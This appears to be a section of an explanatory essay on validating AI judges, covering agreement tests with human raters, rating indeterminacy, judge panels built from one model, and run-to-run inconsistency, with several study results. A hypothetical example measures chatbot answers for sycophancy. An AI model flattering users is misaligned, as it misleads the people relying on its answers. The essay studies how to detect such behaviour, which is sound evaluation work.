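Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including several from 2026, on 20 collections of labels for text, images, sound and video. Models passed in 71 of 201 model-collection pairings with a standard prompt, and in 95 with each model's best prompt. Results depended more on the collection than on the model. Every model passed on restaurant reviews, and none passed on a set of texts about loneliness, although the human raters had an alpha of 0.90 on those texts. Substituting even the best model's labels lowered alpha to 0.61. People can therefore agree almost perfectly on a task that current models do badly, and a judge that has passed on one task still needs testing on the next.

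Omar and colleagues could check the test itself on one image collection that had an answer key. Of their 45 combinations of a model and a prompt, nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those nine passed. None of the other 36 did. This is an impressive result, but people were right about 94% of the images, so agreeing with them was nearly the same as being right. Omar and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't detect errors that the judge shares with the raters.

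Passing the test also means little when people barely agree, because the permitted loss grows with their disagreement. In simulations, a model that gave random labels began to pass once alpha among the human raters fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when alpha is below 0.2. The copy-editors who judged slop agreed too little to meet that threshold.

Omar and colleagues returned to the chatbot safety ratings in the DICES dataset. Four models passed when the panels came from all the raters together, so a developer who looked only at that result would have approved all four. When the team ran the test separately in 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race, only one of the four passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

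### When more than one label is reasonable

All of these tests assume that each rater gives one label per answer. A rater who thinks either label would be reasonable for an answer still has to pick one. Luke Guerdan and colleagues call this "rating indeterminacy" in a 2025 paper on validating AI judges. It can lead a developer to choose the wrong judge, because human raters and AI judges may pick between the labels in different ways.

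Suppose a developer uses 100 answers to test how well two judges detect sycophancy. On 60 of them, only one label is reasonable. The other 40 are like the candle answer, and careful raters would accept either label. When the form makes them choose, most raters give the chatbot the benefit of the doubt, so the majority label on all 40 is "not sycophantic". Judge A gets all 60 clear answers right and labels the 40 doubtful ones "sycophantic". Judge B gets 12 of the clear answers wrong but labels the doubtful ones "not sycophantic".

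| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Clear answers labelled correctly, out of 60 | 60 | 48 |
| Doubtful answers that match the majority, out of 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Match with the majority label | 60% | 88% |
| Labels that raters would accept as reasonable | 100% | 88% |

The developer would choose B by a wide margin, even though B gave 12 unreasonable labels and A gave none. More raters wouldn't help, and B would also do better on the alternative annotator test, because B agrees with most people on the doubtful answers and A does not.

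The remedy is to let raters tick every label they consider reasonable, and to count the judge as wrong only when it chooses a label they rejected. Raters could tick both boxes to save effort, so a project would need to include some answers with only one reasonable label to catch them. The developer would also still have to decide how to label the doubtful cases. If the developer wants to publish the share of sycophantic answers, A's figure will be 40 percentage points higher than B's because of these cases alone. A could be the better judge and still be unsuitable until its instructions say what to do when in doubt.

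### Three judges that were one model

Human labels are expensive, so one alternative is to have several AI judges label each answer and trust them when they agree. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) did this with more than 2.4 million chatbot answers in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*. They sorted the answers by what the chatbot had done, such as complying, refusing, or giving "safe help" (withholding the harmful part and offering a safe alternative).

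Three judges labelled every answer, with an average pairwise kappa of 0.75. But all three were the same small model, Llama-3.1-8B, with differently worded instructions. The kappa is therefore closer to a measure of one rater's self-consistency than of agreement among three raters, and all three judges could make the same mistakes about what counts as safe help.

Gupta and Tanwisuth had one person label 105 of the answers without seeing the automated labels. The person's label matched the judges' final label on 72 of them, for a kappa of 0.56.

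| Label from the human rater | Answers | Judges gave the same label |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance | 38 | 35 |
| Refusal | 21 | 18 |
| Clarification | 15 | 14 |
| Safe help | 27 | 5 |
| Source isolation (treating quoted text as material, not as instructions) | 4 | 0 |

Apart from safe help, the labels matched on 67 of 78 answers, or 86%. The judge was good at recognising the common responses and very bad at recognising safe help, but a developer who saw only the overall kappa would have thought it mediocre at everything. The judges labelled most of the safe help they missed as compliance, so a chatbot that found a careful middle way would have looked as if it simply did what users asked.

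The human rater was not a reliable standard either. Gupta and Tanwisuth later compared the 33 mismatches with the written definitions. Of the 22 that concerned safe help, the human's label fitted the definitions in 12 and the judges' label in seven, while three could not be settled without the user's question. None of the four answers that the human had marked as source isolation fitted its definition. The researchers did this review themselves, with AI assistance, and could see both sets of labels, so their decisions may have been anchored in the same way as the edited TREC labels. But even according to this review, the judges had found only five of about 18 examples of safe help. A second human rater would have shown whether people could apply that category consistently.

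An AI judge can label the same output differently from one run to the next, even when the instructions stay the same, because language models normally choose their words with some randomness. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three models three times each on the same material. In one task, the models judged whether a summary was consistent with the article it summarised. The table gives each model's agreement with itself across runs, then its accuracy against human labels, on a scale where guessing scores 50%.

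| | Alpha with itself | One run | Majority of three runs | Randomness turned off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 0.33 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a smaller version) | 0.63 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3 | 0.79 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

Turning off the randomness makes a model give the same answer every time, but it hid these models' uncertainty without making any of them more accurate. Taking the majority of three runs helped a little. The models were even less consistent when they had to choose the better of two conversations. Qwen 3, the most consistent, gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61% of the time. Newer judges may do better, as GPT-4.1 did when Mao reran it on the scientific questions.

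Models from different companies are a better panel than one model run three times, but they can still share biases. In the TREC follow-up, Thakur and colleagues also gave the 537 mismatches to Meta's Llama-3.1-405B. On the mismatches from the from-scratch topics, Llama's kappa with OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.60, while the independent human rater's kappa with GPT-4o was 0.29. Both models marked about half of the 537 sentences as partially supported, whereas the human favoured full support. The models may have been right, or both may be biased toward the middle option. Their agreement fits either explanation, as it did for the two newest models in Mao's study.

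Disagreement between AI judges is often more informative than agreement. Gupta and Tanwisuth's three judges were unanimous on 80% of the answers that ended up labelled as compliance, but on only 48% of those labelled as safe help. This was a sign of trouble with the safe-help category before any person had read an answer. A developer could use most of the available human labels on answers the judges disagree about. People would still need to read some of the unanimous answers to find mistakes that all the judges share.
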